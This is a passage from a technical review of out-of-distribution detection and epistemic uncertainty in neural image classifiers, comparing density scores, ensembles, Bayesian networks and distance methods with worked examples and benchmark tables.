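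The conclusion also assumes that a given amount of nearby data removes the same amount of error everywhere. When this holds, the two definitions largely agree, as in the earlier example with tabbies and hairless cats, where rarity and expected regret gave the same ranking. If OOD inputs are also spread evenly, the density ratio gives that ranking too. The definitions disagree when some regions are harder to learn than others, as with the target made of 100 narrow strips.

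Defining epistemic uncertainty by nearby data has two advantages. It applies to the aeroplane, for which regret is undefined, and it treats a lucky guess as uncertain. If a network happens to give the right answer far from its training data, its actual regret is zero, although nobody had good reason to trust the answer. A Bayesian's expected regret also treats that guess as uncertain, provided that the candidates disagree on the input.

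Density has the drawback of depending on how the inputs are measured. Suppose the training pictures are spread evenly over brightness values $b$ between 0 and 1. If a program stores $b^2$ instead, the density becomes $1/(2b)$, which is 5 for a dark picture with $b = 0.1$ and 0.56 for a bright one with $b = 0.9$. If inverse density is the measure of uncertainty, the bright picture is now nine times as uncertain as the dark one, although the pictures are the same. The ratio of OOD to ID density does not change, because both densities are multiplied by the same factor. The regret does not change either.

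Tagasovska and Lopez-Paz test their certificates by using them to detect unseen classes. This is a reasonable test if epistemic uncertainty means a lack of nearby data, but an indirect one at best if it means avoidable error. On DCIC, DDU would be the best estimator of epistemic uncertainty by the first definition and one of the worst by the second.

The best image to label next is the one whose label would most reduce the retrained model's error on all future inputs. Neither definition determines which image that is. An image with high regret, for example, may be a poor choice if few future inputs resemble it. Paplhám and colleagues tested this by using the true regret to choose which DCIC images to label. Standard scores from the same network, such as the entropy of its prediction, led to higher accuracy than true regret did in 79 of 81 comparisons.

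Hofman and colleagues conclude that no uncertainty measure is best for every purpose. Mutual information was their best measure for OOD detection, but the epistemic measure based on wrong labels was better for choosing images to label. For withholding predictions, they recommend a measure built from the loss one wants to reduce. For the skin-lesion classifier, their advice would mean judging a filter that removes photographs without a lesion by its AUROC for detecting them, and the rule that sends difficult lesions to a doctor by the errors it prevents. Hüllermeier co-authored both this paper and the regret benchmark, so the two are not fully independent.

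## Inputs that both kinds of score get wrong

One-class scores and uncertainty estimates fail on some of the same inputs. Li and colleagues argue that this happens because they measure whether a classifier's features are unusual or its label is uncertain. An input can come from a different distribution and still have ordinary features and a confident label.

### Unfamiliar inputs with familiar features

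Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 to about 95% accuracy on three CIFAR-10 classes (aeroplanes, cats and trucks), then gave it pictures of dogs. In a plot of the network's features, the dogs overlapped almost entirely with the cats, and Mahalanobis distance detected them with an AUROC of only 0.537. Training did not reward the network for telling cats from dogs, because this would not have helped it separate its three classes.

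In feature collapse, a network gives an out-of-distribution input, such as a dog, the same features as an in-distribution one, such as a cat. *Out of Distribution Data Detection Using Dropout Bayesian Neural Networks* (2022) describes this as a problem of a network's later layers. The dog then also has the same logits as the cat, so certificates and energy scores both fail to detect it.

Ordinary training can cause collapse even in a linear model. Suppose an image consists of two numbers, where $x_1$ separates animals from vehicles and $x_2$ is 1 for dogs and 0 for everything else. The network computes one feature, $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$. If the training set contains no dogs, the data never affect $w_2$, and weight decay shrinks it to zero. A dog and a cat with the same $x_1$ then have the same feature. Without weight decay, $w_2$ would keep its random starting value, and the dog would probably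 stand out from the training images.

The 2022 paper cites a suggestion to estimate epistemic uncertainty from earlier layers, which have discarded less information. A deep ensemble may also detect the dog if its members have discarded different information, but they all learn from the same labels, and predicting those labels doesn't require the information that separates dogs from cats.

### The oracle and the irrelevant features

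Li and colleagues trained an "oracle" to estimate how much of the error no feature-based score could remove. The oracle is a linear classifier that learns from the features of both ID and OOD images, which a real detector cannot do. They took features from two ResNets and two vision transformers trained on ImageNet, and used ImageNet-OOD, Textures and iNaturalist as the OOD datasets. They define irreducible error as 1 minus the oracle's AUROC on held-out images. On ImageNet-OOD, this error was still over 5 percentage points for ViT-G/14 DINOv2, a very large model pretrained on internet-scale data.

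The oracle is an approximate limit, because it is linear and many detectors are not. Suppose a single feature follows a standard normal distribution for ID images, while half the OOD images are centred at 5 and half at −5. A linear classifier can only rank images by increasing or decreasing feature value, so its AUROC is 0.5, whereas scoring images by their distance from zero gives an AUROC above 0.999. By the lemma in the previous section, the ratio of the two feature densities sets the true limit, so the irreducible error may be smaller than the oracle's error.

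Mahalanobis distance did much worse than the oracle, and Li and colleagues attribute a large part of the difference to irrelevant features. They applied PCA to the ID and OOD features together and kept the number of components (32, 64, 128 or 256) that gave the best AUROC. Mahalanobis distance on these components beat the ordinary version by more than 10 percentage points on average.

Irrelevant features can make a distance score much worse at detecting OOD inputs. Suppose OOD inputs differ from ID inputs by three standard deviations on one feature. Squared distance on that feature alone has an AUROC of 0.97. If we add 100 independent features that have the same distribution in both groups, the AUROC falls to about 0.67, because the random variation they add to the squared distance is larger than the increase caused by the shift.

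An engineer without OOD examples cannot make this selection. The 32 components that helped one vision transformer detect ImageNet-OOD made it worse at detecting Textures and iNaturalist. Two methods, Relative Mahalanobis and ViM, are designed to reduce the influence of irrelevant features using only ID data. On the vision transformers, they did little or no better than ordinary Mahalanobis distance.

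### Ambiguous images and confident mistakes

Logit-based scores also fail on some ordinary ID images. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes, and a good classifier should be unsure which one the official label names. Li and colleagues used human annotations to find these images, and logit-based scores separated them from ImageNet-OOD images with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

This failure comes from aleatoric uncertainty, so mutual information can avoid it in principle, as it does for the animal seen from behind.

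Confident mistakes are harder to fix. Li and colleagues trained a small network to tell cars from trucks, then showed it pictures of dogs. It labelled many of them trucks, about as confidently as it labelled real trucks. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet was as confident about pictures of striped textures as about in-distribution images. Disagreement between networks helps here only if other networks that fit the same training data would choose a different label.

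Across 14 models and three OOD datasets, the largest-softmax score accepted 66.5% of OOD images on average at the threshold that accepts 95% of ID images. The averages for entropy, energy and the largest logit were also above 60%. Larger models did better. On Textures, the rate was 66.2% for a ResNet-50 and 48.0% for ViT-G/14 DINOv2.

They found even higher rates for text. The language model BART, trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, accepted 95% to 96% of examples from SNLI, a dataset based on image captions. A random score would accept 95%. On QNLI, which is based on questions about Wikipedia, the rates were 83% to 88% in their table but above 92% in their text.

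SNLI uses the same task and the same three labels as the training data. If BART still classifies SNLI examples correctly, its confidence is justified, and the detector has failed only if a change of source counts as OOD. The dogs labelled as trucks are better evidence for Li and colleagues' case, because none of the available labels is right.

### Why a better density model can detect less

The abstract of *Position* (2025), the conference version of the paper, criticises only supervised classifiers. The extended version also covers density models, which need no labels. Its example is the pair of bell curves from the previous section, both with standard deviation 1, centred at 0 for ID inputs and at 2 for OOD inputs. The AUROC values in that section and below were calculated for this report from those curves.

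Let $I$ be a random ID input and $O$ a random OOD input. The likelihood ratio rises with $x$, so its AUROC is the probability that $O > I$. The difference $O-I$ is normal with mean 2 and variance 2, which gives

$$P(O>I) = \Phi(\sqrt2) \approx 0.92$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal number is below $z$. A perfect model of the ID density instead ranks inputs by their distance from 0. $O$ is further from 0 than $I$ when $O-I$ and $O+I$ have the same sign. These two quantities are independent and have the same distribution, so the AUROC is

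$$P(|O|>|I|) = \Phi(\sqrt2)^2+\Phi(-\sqrt2)^2 \approx 0.86$$

Li and colleagues then move the centre of the density model away from the true value of 0. The table shows the effect, along with the result if the OOD inputs were centred at −2 instead. The second column is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the model from the true ID distribution.

| Centre of the model | Divergence from the truth | AUROC, OOD centred at 2 | AUROC, OOD centred at −2 |
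|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 0.92 | 0.50 |
| −3 | 4.5 | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.92 |

Moving the centre to the left makes the model less accurate but improves detection of OOD inputs on the right. Li and colleagues conclude that density is the wrong quantity, but the improvement depends on knowing which side the OOD inputs are on. If half are centred at 2 and half at −2, the model centred at −1 has an AUROC of 0.71, while the correct model still has 0.86. No score can exceed 0.86 in that case, because the likelihood ratio rises with distance from 0. An accurate density is therefore a reasonable guide when OOD inputs are equally likely on either side.

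Li and colleagues found the same conflict in real features. They fitted one Gaussian per ImageNet class to the features of a ResNet-50, then gradually replaced the estimated covariance with the identity matrix. The model's fit to held-out ID images kept getting worse, but its AUROC on ImageNet-OOD rose steadily.

This can happen when the OOD shift lies in a high-variance direction, which Mahalanobis distance weights less. In the earlier example with feature variances of 4 and 0.01, Mahalanobis distance detects the OOD group centred at (3, 0) with an AUROC of 0.72, compared with 0.75 for plain distance from the mean. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) attributes failures of a different detector to the same effect.

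Generative models of whole images had similar problems. Normalizing flows that fitted photographs of faces better were not consistently better at detecting CIFAR-10 images. A diffusion transformer, which learns to remove noise from images, detected iNaturalist images reasonably well but Textures images very poorly. Although it was trained only on ImageNet, it often rebuilt noisy textures accurately, so its error on them was low.

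Density can also be too detailed. Li and colleagues imagine a training set with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. If cats and dogs are equally common, and the breeds within each species are too, each cat breed accounts for 5% of the images and each dog breed for 0.05%. A model that captures breeds then rates every dog as 100 times as unusual as a cat. This difference is irrelevant to detecting other animals, and a support-estimating score that ignored it would do better.

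### Does epistemic uncertainty vanish with unlimited data?

Hofman and colleagues describe OOD detection as a standard test of epistemic uncertainty, since an input from an unseen distribution seems a clear case of ignorance. Li and colleagues object that epistemic uncertainty shrinks as ID data accumulate. With unlimited ID data, they argue, the posterior collapses to a single set of parameters and epistemic uncertainty vanishes for every input. An image of an aeroplane would still be OOD for a cat-dog classifier, so epistemic uncertainty must measure something other than whether an input is OOD.

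They support the argument with a last-layer Laplace approximation. They took features from a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet and fitted a Bayesian output layer for aeroplanes, dogs and trucks. As they added training images, the posterior narrowed and performance worsened, approaching that of an ordinary output layer.

Some models have no epistemic uncertainty about out-of-distribution inputs. D'Angelo and Henning (2021), in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*, describe a learner that considers only two functions, which differ at every input. Once the data rule one out, the learner is certain about all inputs, including those unlike anything it has seen.

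D'Angelo and Henning contrast the two-function learner with a Gaussian process whose kernel is $e^{-\lVert x-x'\rVert^2/(2l^2)}$, and whose uncertainty starts at the same level everywhere and falls only near training points. Strictly speaking, unlimited data on an interval would eventually remove this model's uncertainty everywhere, because its functions are so smooth that their values on the interval determine their values everywhere else.

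The rougher kernel $e^{-|x-x'|}$ gives an exact counterexample. However much data covers the interval from 0 to 1, the posterior variance at a distance $d$ beyond either end is $1-e^{-2d}$. At $d = 1$, that is 86% of the variance before training.

Neural networks can retain uncertainty in the same way. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues prove in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (2021) that if an input feature is zero in every training example, the posterior for a first-layer weight on that feature equals its prior, provided the prior treats the weight as independent of the others. The weight is always multiplied by zero during training, so it doesn't affect the likelihood. In MNIST, the corner pixels are always black, so adding more digits would not change the posterior for the weights on them. The same is true of the uncovered third direction in the earlier three-feature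 example. Andrew Gordon Wilson co-wrote both this paper and Li and colleagues'.

### A small uncertainty can still rank inputs

Even if the posterior collapses in every direction, detection can still work, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. In the Bayesian linear regression described earlier, if the training features vary in every direction, the posterior variance approaches $s/n$ times the squared Mahalanobis distance. The variance goes to zero as $n$ grows, but it ranks inputs more and more as Mahalanobis distance does, so its AUROC approaches that of Mahalanobis distance. That AUROC may be low, as with the dogs, but the shrinking variance is not the cause.

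This may also explain the result of the Laplace experiment. Li and colleagues plotted the largest softmax probability of the averaged prediction, which combines aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. As the epistemic part shrinks, this score approaches the softmax score of a single network. Mutual information isolates the epistemic part, so its ranking of inputs could stay the same even as its values shrink. The experiment shows that the benefit of averaging over output layers fades with more data, but does not test whether epistemic uncertainty alone stops detecting OOD inputs.

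### When real networks stay uncertain

Real networks lie between these cases. *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* (2017) found that epistemic uncertainty fell as the training set grew but rose considerably on test images far from the training data.

The uncertainty of a Bayesian output layer on fixed features depends on how much the training features vary in each direction. Real features probably vary at least slightly in most directions, so enough data will reduce the uncertainty in those directions, but this can take a lot of data. Suppose the features have a variance of 0.0001 in one direction, and the noise variance and prior precision are both 1. After 1,000 training inputs, the posterior variance for a feature vector of length 1 in that direction is 0.91, so the direction is still practically uncovered. After a million inputs, the variance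 is 0.01 and the direction is well covered.

By contrast, ordinary training with weight decay pushes the weights on always-black pixels towards zero, as in the example of feature collapse. If this happens in every member of a deep ensemble, a bright corner pixel barely affects their predictions, so the members agree. This agreement comes from the training procedure and doesn't indicate how much data they had.

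A full Bayesian network keeps random weights on those pixels, but its predictions become less accurate when the pixels change. Izmailov and colleagues tested a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 images with the strongest pixelation. Accurate sampling from the posterior gave 44% accuracy, compared with 69% for ordinary training, although the Bayesian network was over five points better on clean images. Its uncertainty about the pixelated images might help detect covariate shift, but the ordinary network would be the better choice for labelling them.

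D'Angelo and Henning describe a similar trade-off in the choice of prior. They fitted a periodic curve with two Gaussian processes, one of which assumed that the function was periodic. The periodic model had about half the test error of the other (0.014 against 0.029), but it was also confident far outside the training data. If the pattern continues there, that confidence is justified and an OOD alarm would be useless for deciding whether to trust the prediction.

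Uncertainty away from the training data can also depend on an irrelevant property of the input, such as brightness. D'Angelo and Henning's kernel formula implies that halving the brightness of every pixel divides the posterior variance by four in an infinitely wide ReLU network without bias terms. A dim photograph of an aeroplane could therefore score lower than a bright photograph of an unusual cat. In their test of an infinitely wide ReLU network with bias terms allowed, on pairs of handwritten digits, the most uncertain digit had much higher uncertainty than the least uncertain picture of clothing. Comparing these extremes shows that the two groups overlap, but not how often a picture of clothing scores lower than a digit.

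### Attempts to repair the detectors

Li and colleagues tested several common remedies, including outlier exposure, which adds OOD images to the training data and trains the classifier to spread its probability evenly over the classes when it sees them. Outlier exposure improved detection on most unseen-class datasets but not on MNIST digits, which look very different from photographs. It also lowered accuracy on shifted pictures of known classes by more than 10%, because the network had learned to give low-confidence predictions on a wide range of images.

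Another remedy is to add a class for everything else. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. It then put bottles and cans into the extra class but did poorly on hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than like cups.

Adding a feature-based score to a logit-based one helped some models on Textures but brought no clear advantage on iNaturalist or ImageNet-OOD. Combining the scores cannot help with dogs that share the features of cats, because both scores are computed from the same information.

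Pretraining on many classes was more promising, since it trains a network to make more distinctions. But some of the benefit on ImageNet-OOD is misleading, because the benchmark's images come from the larger ImageNet-21K collection, and the models that improved most had already been trained on it.

### Do detectors work on the shifts that matter?

An engineer could accept all of this and still defend existing detectors if they catch the inputs a particular system will receive. Few papers have replied to Li and colleagues directly. Balachandran calls his work complementary to theirs and reports a similar gap. In 19 settings, a classifier with access to OOD labels separated in-distribution from OOD inputs with an AUROC of 0.87 to 1.00, and no detector without those labels did as well.

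But Balachandran also traces one failure to a faulty test. A detector had an AUROC of 0.326 on a set of scanned documents because memos, the supposedly OOD class, were in its training data, so it correctly scored them as familiar. After he removed the memos from training and refitted the model, the AUROC rose to 0.911.

Other results give the practical defence some support. Müller and Hein, in *Mahalanobis++*, count Mahalanobis scores among the most effective for ImageNet-scale detection, although performance varies greatly between models. They found that scaling every feature vector to the same length reduces this problem. This fix uses no OOD data, so at least some of the poor results come from correctable details rather than from the question the score addresses.

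*Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) supports both sides. The best classifier in its tests had an average FPR@95 of 21.2% on other OOD datasets, and cleaning 11 such datasets lowered the average error from 22.6% to 12.2%. On the paper's own dataset, taken from ImageNet's validation set, the same classifier's FPR@95 was 65.0%, and no combination of classifier and detector got below 64.4%. The lower figures are somewhat optimistic because they use the best of 21 detectors for each dataset.

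The practical defence therefore depends on which inputs are expected. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) notes that the methods that work on natural photographs may differ from those that work on medical images, where feature-based scores might do especially well. An engineer who can collect a few hundred examples of the expected shift can check whether a detector catches them. This test provides little assurance about shifts that nobody anticipated. In Li and colleagues' cat-and-dog example, a network with 95% accuracy can fail on an animal that is not one of its classes.

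## How the methods compare in measured tests

AUROC values for one method can differ a lot between studies, even with the same training data. DDU, which fits one Gaussian per class to a network's features, detected SVHN images with an AUROC of 0.663 in Postels and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests. Hofman and colleagues, also using CIFAR-10 as the ID dataset, measured an average of 0.935 for DDU on far-OOD images. The networks, training settings and OOD datasets all differed. A fair comparison of one-class scores with model uncertainty therefore needs to test both in the same study.

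### Five known classes and five unseen ones

Tagasovska and Lopez-Paz ran an early comparison of these methods to test their certificates. They randomly split the ten classes in each of four datasets into five for training and five as OOD inputs. They trained two kinds of image network on the training classes and computed all the scores from the last layer, except mutual information from Monte Carlo dropout, which required training a separate network. They had no OOD examples for choosing hyperparameters, so they averaged the AUROC over the settings they tried.

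| Score | CIFAR-10 | Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orthonormal certificates | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| Dropout mutual information | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Softmax entropy | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| Bayesian linear regression | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.56 |
| Distance to nearest neighbours | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Random network distillation | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.56 |
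| Deep SVDD | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| Classifier trained on OOD examples | 0.94 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

Certificates and dropout practically tied, each averaging 0.90. Tagasovska and Lopez-Paz name softmax entropy as the runner-up, at 0.87, which is correct only if dropout is excluded. Entropy is still a strong baseline, because it can be computed directly from any ordinary classifier's output, and it beat both certificates and dropout on SVHN.

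Certificates were also much less sensitive to their settings than nearest-neighbour distance was. The standard deviation across settings was at most 0.01 for certificates and between 0.10 and 0.13 for the distance. Low sensitivity matters when an engineer has no OOD examples to tune with.

Deep SVDD did little better than guessing. Its original tests treated a single class as normal, and Tagasovska and Lopez-Paz conclude that it fails when the known data are more diverse. To see how this could happen, suppose each of the five known classes has its own feature, which is 1 for that class and 0 for the others. A linear layer that maps all five classes to one centre also maps every weighted average of them there, so an unseen animal halfway between a cat and a dog would score zero. With one known class, the layer only has to map one feature vector to the centre and can still respond to everything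 else. Random network distillation may have a related problem. When its predictor learns to copy the target on five separate groups of features, it may also learn to copy the target between them.

However, diversity cannot be the whole explanation, because certificates also map all five classes to one value and still scored between 0.78 and 0.91 without the orthonormality penalty. The tests do not isolate the cause of the difference.

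### Ensembles, densities and evidential networks on larger data

Hofman and colleagues tested about two dozen methods on ImageNet and CIFAR-10. For ImageNet, they started from a ResNet-50 pretrained on the dataset and trained it for 20 more epochs. For CIFAR-10, they trained ResNet-18 networks from scratch. They took most settings from the papers that introduced the methods and ran each method three times.

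The near-OOD images for ImageNet came from SSB-hard, whose classes are easy to confuse with ImageNet's, and from NINCO, a set of 5,879 images that people checked one by one for ImageNet objects. The far-OOD images came from iNaturalist and Textures. The table gives the AUROC for selected methods.

| Method | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.777 | 0.779 | 0.872 | 0.912 |
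| Single network with temperature scaling | 0.788 | 0.803 | 0.874 | 0.919 |
| Deep ensemble, mutual information | 0.783 | 0.820 | 0.901 | 0.928 |
| Same ensemble, credal wrapper | 0.800 | 0.828 | 0.918 | 0.952 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.785 | 0.821 | 0.868 | 0.901 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.773 | 0.780 | 0.838 | 0.894 |
| Ten output layers, one feature extractor | 0.681 | 0.733 | 0.502 | 0.498 |
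| DDU | 0.681 | 0.798 | 0.899 | 0.935 |
| Evidential network | 0.735 | 0.743 | 0.861 | 0.890 |
| Posterior network | 0.547 | 0.564 | 0.837 | 0.887 |

On CIFAR-10, DDU's density score and the ensemble's mutual information were about equally good. On ImageNet, the ensemble did better, especially on near-OOD images, where DDU also did much worse than a single ordinary network.

The number of images per class may explain part of this gap. A ResNet-50 has 2,048 features, but ImageNet has only about 1,300 training images per class. That is too few to determine a separate covariance matrix for each class, as the original DDU uses. CIFAR-10 has about 4,500 training images per class for 512 features, so the estimates are much more reliable.

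Both evidential methods did worse than the single network in all four columns, and the posterior network did worst of all the methods on ImageNet. Hofman and colleagues see this as further support for the criticism that evidential networks do not represent epistemic uncertainty faithfully.

The CIFAR-10 figures nearly match those in Paplhám and colleagues' regret benchmark, so the two papers should count as one piece of evidence about OOD detection.

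### Near and far shifts

Distance-based scores often do relatively better as the shift becomes larger. On ImageNet, DDU's AUROC was 0.096 below the single network's on near-OOD images but 0.019 above it on far-OOD images. This pattern would be expected from feature collapse, since a network may map an image of a dog to the same features as a cat but is less likely to do this with an image of a texture.

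*Don't Collapse Your Features* (Ray, 2026) found a similar pattern on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18 networks. The OOD inputs were SVHN images, pictures from 50 CIFAR-100 classes with no close counterpart in CIFAR-10, and random noise. The ensemble had five networks, and its score was the variance of its members' probabilities, summed over the classes. The nearest-neighbour and Mahalanobis scores both used the last-layer features of the single network.

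| Method | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | SVHN | CIFAR-100 | Noise | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network, largest softmax | 87.1% | 0.859 | 0.827 | 0.914 | 0.867 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 93.0% | 0.875 | 0.839 | 0.905 | 0.873 |
| Deep ensemble | 95.3% | 0.877 | 0.878 | 0.893 | 0.883 |
| Evidential network | 82.0% | 0.843 | 0.795 | 0.937 | 0.858 |
| Nearest neighbours | 87.1% | 0.850 | 0.849 | 0.991 | 0.897 |
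| Mahalanobis distance | 87.1% | 0.607 | 0.575 | 0.856 | 0.679 |
| Ray's combined method | 93.1% | 0.937 | 0.908 | 1.000 | 0.948 |

Nearest neighbours averaged higher than the ensemble only because of the noise images. On the other two datasets, the ensemble averaged 0.877 and nearest neighbours 0.850. Based on these figures, an engineer who expects unseen objects rather than random pixels would prefer the ensemble. The ensemble's variance detected noise less well than a single network's softmax score, probably because the ensemble's members made similar predictions for many noise images.

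The accuracies suggest that the comparison is not entirely fair. Averaging five networks usually raises accuracy by a few points at most, so the ensemble's members were probably much better than the single network. Nearest neighbours and Mahalanobis distance used that weaker network's features, and might have done better with features from a network as good as the ensemble's members.

*A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2026) tests the effect of distance more systematically. It groups OOD datasets into near, mid and far by comparing image features from CLIP, a model trained on pictures and their captions. By this measure, SVHN is a mid shift for CIFAR-10 and a far shift for Tiny ImageNet.

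The comparison mainly used measures that combine a score's ability to detect errors and OOD inputs with the classifier's accuracy, and did not use AUROC. Statistical tests identified groups of methods that were indistinguishable from the best. For VGG-13 networks trained from scratch, energy and the largest logit were among the best scores on near-OOD images. On mid and far images, the best group consisted mainly of scores that use the geometry of the features, such as similarity to a typical example of each class.

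This pattern did not hold for a vision transformer fine-tuned from a pretrained model. Two scores stayed among the best at every distance: GradNorm, which measures the size of a gradient of the loss, and the reconstruction error of kernel PCA, a non-linear version of PCA. The reconstruction error is a one-class score once the features are fixed. The two networks differed in both architecture and pretraining, so the results don't show which of these changed the ranking.

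Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier also note that different methods performed best on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 in the original OpenOOD benchmark. A change from ten to a hundred classes can therefore be enough to make a ranking unreliable.

### The choice of disagreement measure

The "credal wrapper" row in the table of Hofman and colleagues' results uses the same ten networks as the row above it and differs only in the formula for their disagreement. For each class, the credal wrapper takes the lowest and highest probability that any network gives. The score is the difference between the highest and lowest entropy among all predictions within these limits.

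In the earlier example of a slightly unusual cat, two members gave "cat" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.7, and the mutual information was 0.032. The entropies of these predictions are 0.325 and 0.611, so the credal score is their difference, 0.286. The sizes of the two scores are not comparable, and the two measures can also rank pictures differently.

This change raised AUROC in all four columns without further training. It also reversed the ranking of DDU and the ensemble on far-OOD images for CIFAR-10. DDU's 0.935 is slightly better than the ensemble's 0.928 with mutual information, but clearly worse than its 0.952 with the credal score. Whether one-class scores beat ensembles may therefore depend on the formula used to score the ensemble.

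The comparison also depends on which score the single network uses as a baseline. Temperature scaling divides all the logits by one number, which the engineer chooses on held-out ID images. This leaves the predicted class unchanged but can change how inputs rank by confidence. On ImageNet's near-OOD images, one network with temperature scaling scored 0.788, slightly higher than ten networks using mutual information.

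### Small training sets and pretrained networks

One might expect model uncertainty to help most when training data are scarce. Raina and Schmah (2025) tested this with 500 to 5,000 training images in *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers*. They used Bayesian networks, which learn a mean and a spread for every weight, and drew 500 sets of weights from each network to compute its scores.

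The first experiment used small networks trained from scratch on MNIST digits, with clothing, letters and characters from other scripts as the OOD images. The second used ResNet-18 networks pretrained on ImageNet and then trained on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. Its OOD images came from SVHN, CIFAR-100, Places365 (photographs of scenes) and Textures. The table gives the average AUROC over the four OOD datasets in each experiment. The nearest-neighbour score compares an ordinary network's logits for an input with its logits for the training images.

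| Score | MNIST, 500 images | MNIST, 1,000 | MNIST, 5,000 | CIFAR-10, 5,000, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual information, Bayesian network | 0.867 | 0.904 | 0.953 | 0.687 |
| Entropy of the averaged prediction, Bayesian network | 0.858 | 0.918 | 0.956 | 0.912 |
| Largest averaged logit, Bayesian network | 0.892 | 0.935 | 0.964 | 0.926 |
| Nearest neighbours, ordinary network | 0.860 | 0.854 | 0.922 | 0.818 |
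| Softmax entropy, ordinary network | 0.468 | 0.733 | 0.794 | 0.905 |

On MNIST, the Bayesian network's advantage over softmax entropy was largest with 500 training images. With so little data, the ordinary network often made more confident predictions on OOD images than on digits, so softmax entropy did worse than guessing. Part of the advantage may come from better classification, since the Bayesian network labelled 92.6% of the digits correctly and the ordinary one 84.2%.

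The advantage over nearest neighbours followed a different pattern. Mutual information led by 0.050 with 1,000 images but by only 0.007 with 500, and with 500 nearest neighbours did better on two of the four OOD datasets. These results support using Bayesian methods rather than a plain softmax score when the training set is small, but they don't show that small training sets favour scores based on model disagreement over scores based on distance.

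Mutual information was one of the better scores on MNIST but the worst on pretrained CIFAR-10 networks. Raina and Schmah attribute the drop to the prior, which was a single Gaussian for each weight on CIFAR-10 and a mixture of two Gaussians on MNIST. Another possible reason is that all the sampled networks started from the same pretrained weights, so they may have shared most of their features. The dataset and architecture also changed, so the experiment cannot separate these explanations.

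The results on Textures suggest how mutual information failed. Detecting 95% of the textures required flagging 55% of the CIFAR-10 images, but the AUROC was only 0.56. For both to be true, those 55% of CIFAR-10 images must have scored higher, on average, than about three-quarters of the textures. The textures therefore mostly had middling scores, above those of easy CIFAR-10 images but below those of difficult ones. This would happen if the sampled networks all gave similarly uncertain predictions for textures but conflicting predictions for difficult CIFAR-10 images, as in Xia and Bouganis's explanation for ensembles.

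Averaging the logits in the same networks gave an AUROC of 0.926, compared with 0.907 for the largest logit of the ordinary network. The Bayesian network therefore helped detect out-of-distribution inputs even where disagreement between its samples did not help.

Hofman and colleagues shared features to a more extreme degree, with ten output layers on one feature extractor. On CIFAR-10, the mutual information from these layers detected out-of-distribution inputs no better than guessing. When the features are fixed, a linear output layer trained with the usual loss and some weight decay has only one best solution. Different starting weights should therefore lead to almost the same layer, and the small remaining differences reflect when training stopped rather than what the data leave uncertain.

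Pretraining can also make the test easier, because a network pretrained on ImageNet may already have learned to recognise some of the OOD classes used with CIFAR-10. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier acknowledge that they did not fully check their pretrained transformer for this overlap.

### Dropout and the number of classes

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier also compared scores with and without Monte Carlo dropout, using 50 passes. For each ID dataset and each of eight OOD datasets, they report the best result of either kind. Dropout gave the better result on:

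- one of the eight OOD datasets for CIFAR-10, which has 10 classes;
- four for a version of CIFAR-100 with its classes merged into 20 groups;
- four for the ordinary CIFAR-100, with 100 classes;
- all eight for Tiny ImageNet, with 200 classes.

They conclude that dropout helps more as the number of classes grows. But on Tiny ImageNet, dropout reduced the measured risk by only 1% to 3%, and the datasets differ in more than their number of classes. The dropout results also include scores such as the entropy of the averaged prediction, so they don't show that disagreement itself becomes more useful.

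### Tuning on out-of-distribution examples

Ray's own method had the highest average in the CIFAR-10 comparison, at 0.948, but it is not a one-class score. It takes features from an early and a late stage of the network, scales them to length 1 and computes the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class. A small second network combines this distance with the similarity to the nearest class mean and the prediction's entropy. That network was trained on CIFAR-10 images, 5,000 SVHN images and 2,000 noise images, so two of the three test datasets resemble its training examples. The SVHN test images were different from the training ones but came from the same collection.

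Training on SVHN made little difference, however. In an earlier version of the method, leaving SVHN out of training raised the AUROC on SVHN from 0.916 to 0.922 and lowered it on CIFAR-100 from 0.896 to 0.891. The 0.891 is the CIFAR-100 result, though Ray reports it as the SVHN result. The version trained only with noise still averaged 0.907 on the two datasets, compared with 0.877 for the ensemble. The advantage therefore doesn't depend on SVHN examples, though training on noise and using early features may both contribute. With only late features, the AUROC on SVHN fell from 0.916 to 0.899.

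Ray's method includes CenterLoss, an extra loss that pulls each image's features towards the mean of its class. Removing it raised the average from 0.937 to 0.948. But Ray trained the version without it only once, and five runs with it ranged from 0.921 to 0.945, so chance could explain much of the difference. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier's results suggest that tight clustering helps some scores. In their networks trained from scratch, comparison with class means worked best where the features of each class clustered tightly around their mean.

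Tuning also affected a test outside image classification. *Comparison of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Ebert, Catalan Aragall and colleagues, 2026) studied a neural network that replaces the most computationally intensive part of a fluid simulation. If a detector flags an input, the program can return to the original simulation. The training data described flow past a cylinder. The three OOD datasets contained the same flow further from the cylinder, a steady flow between two plates, and random numbers.

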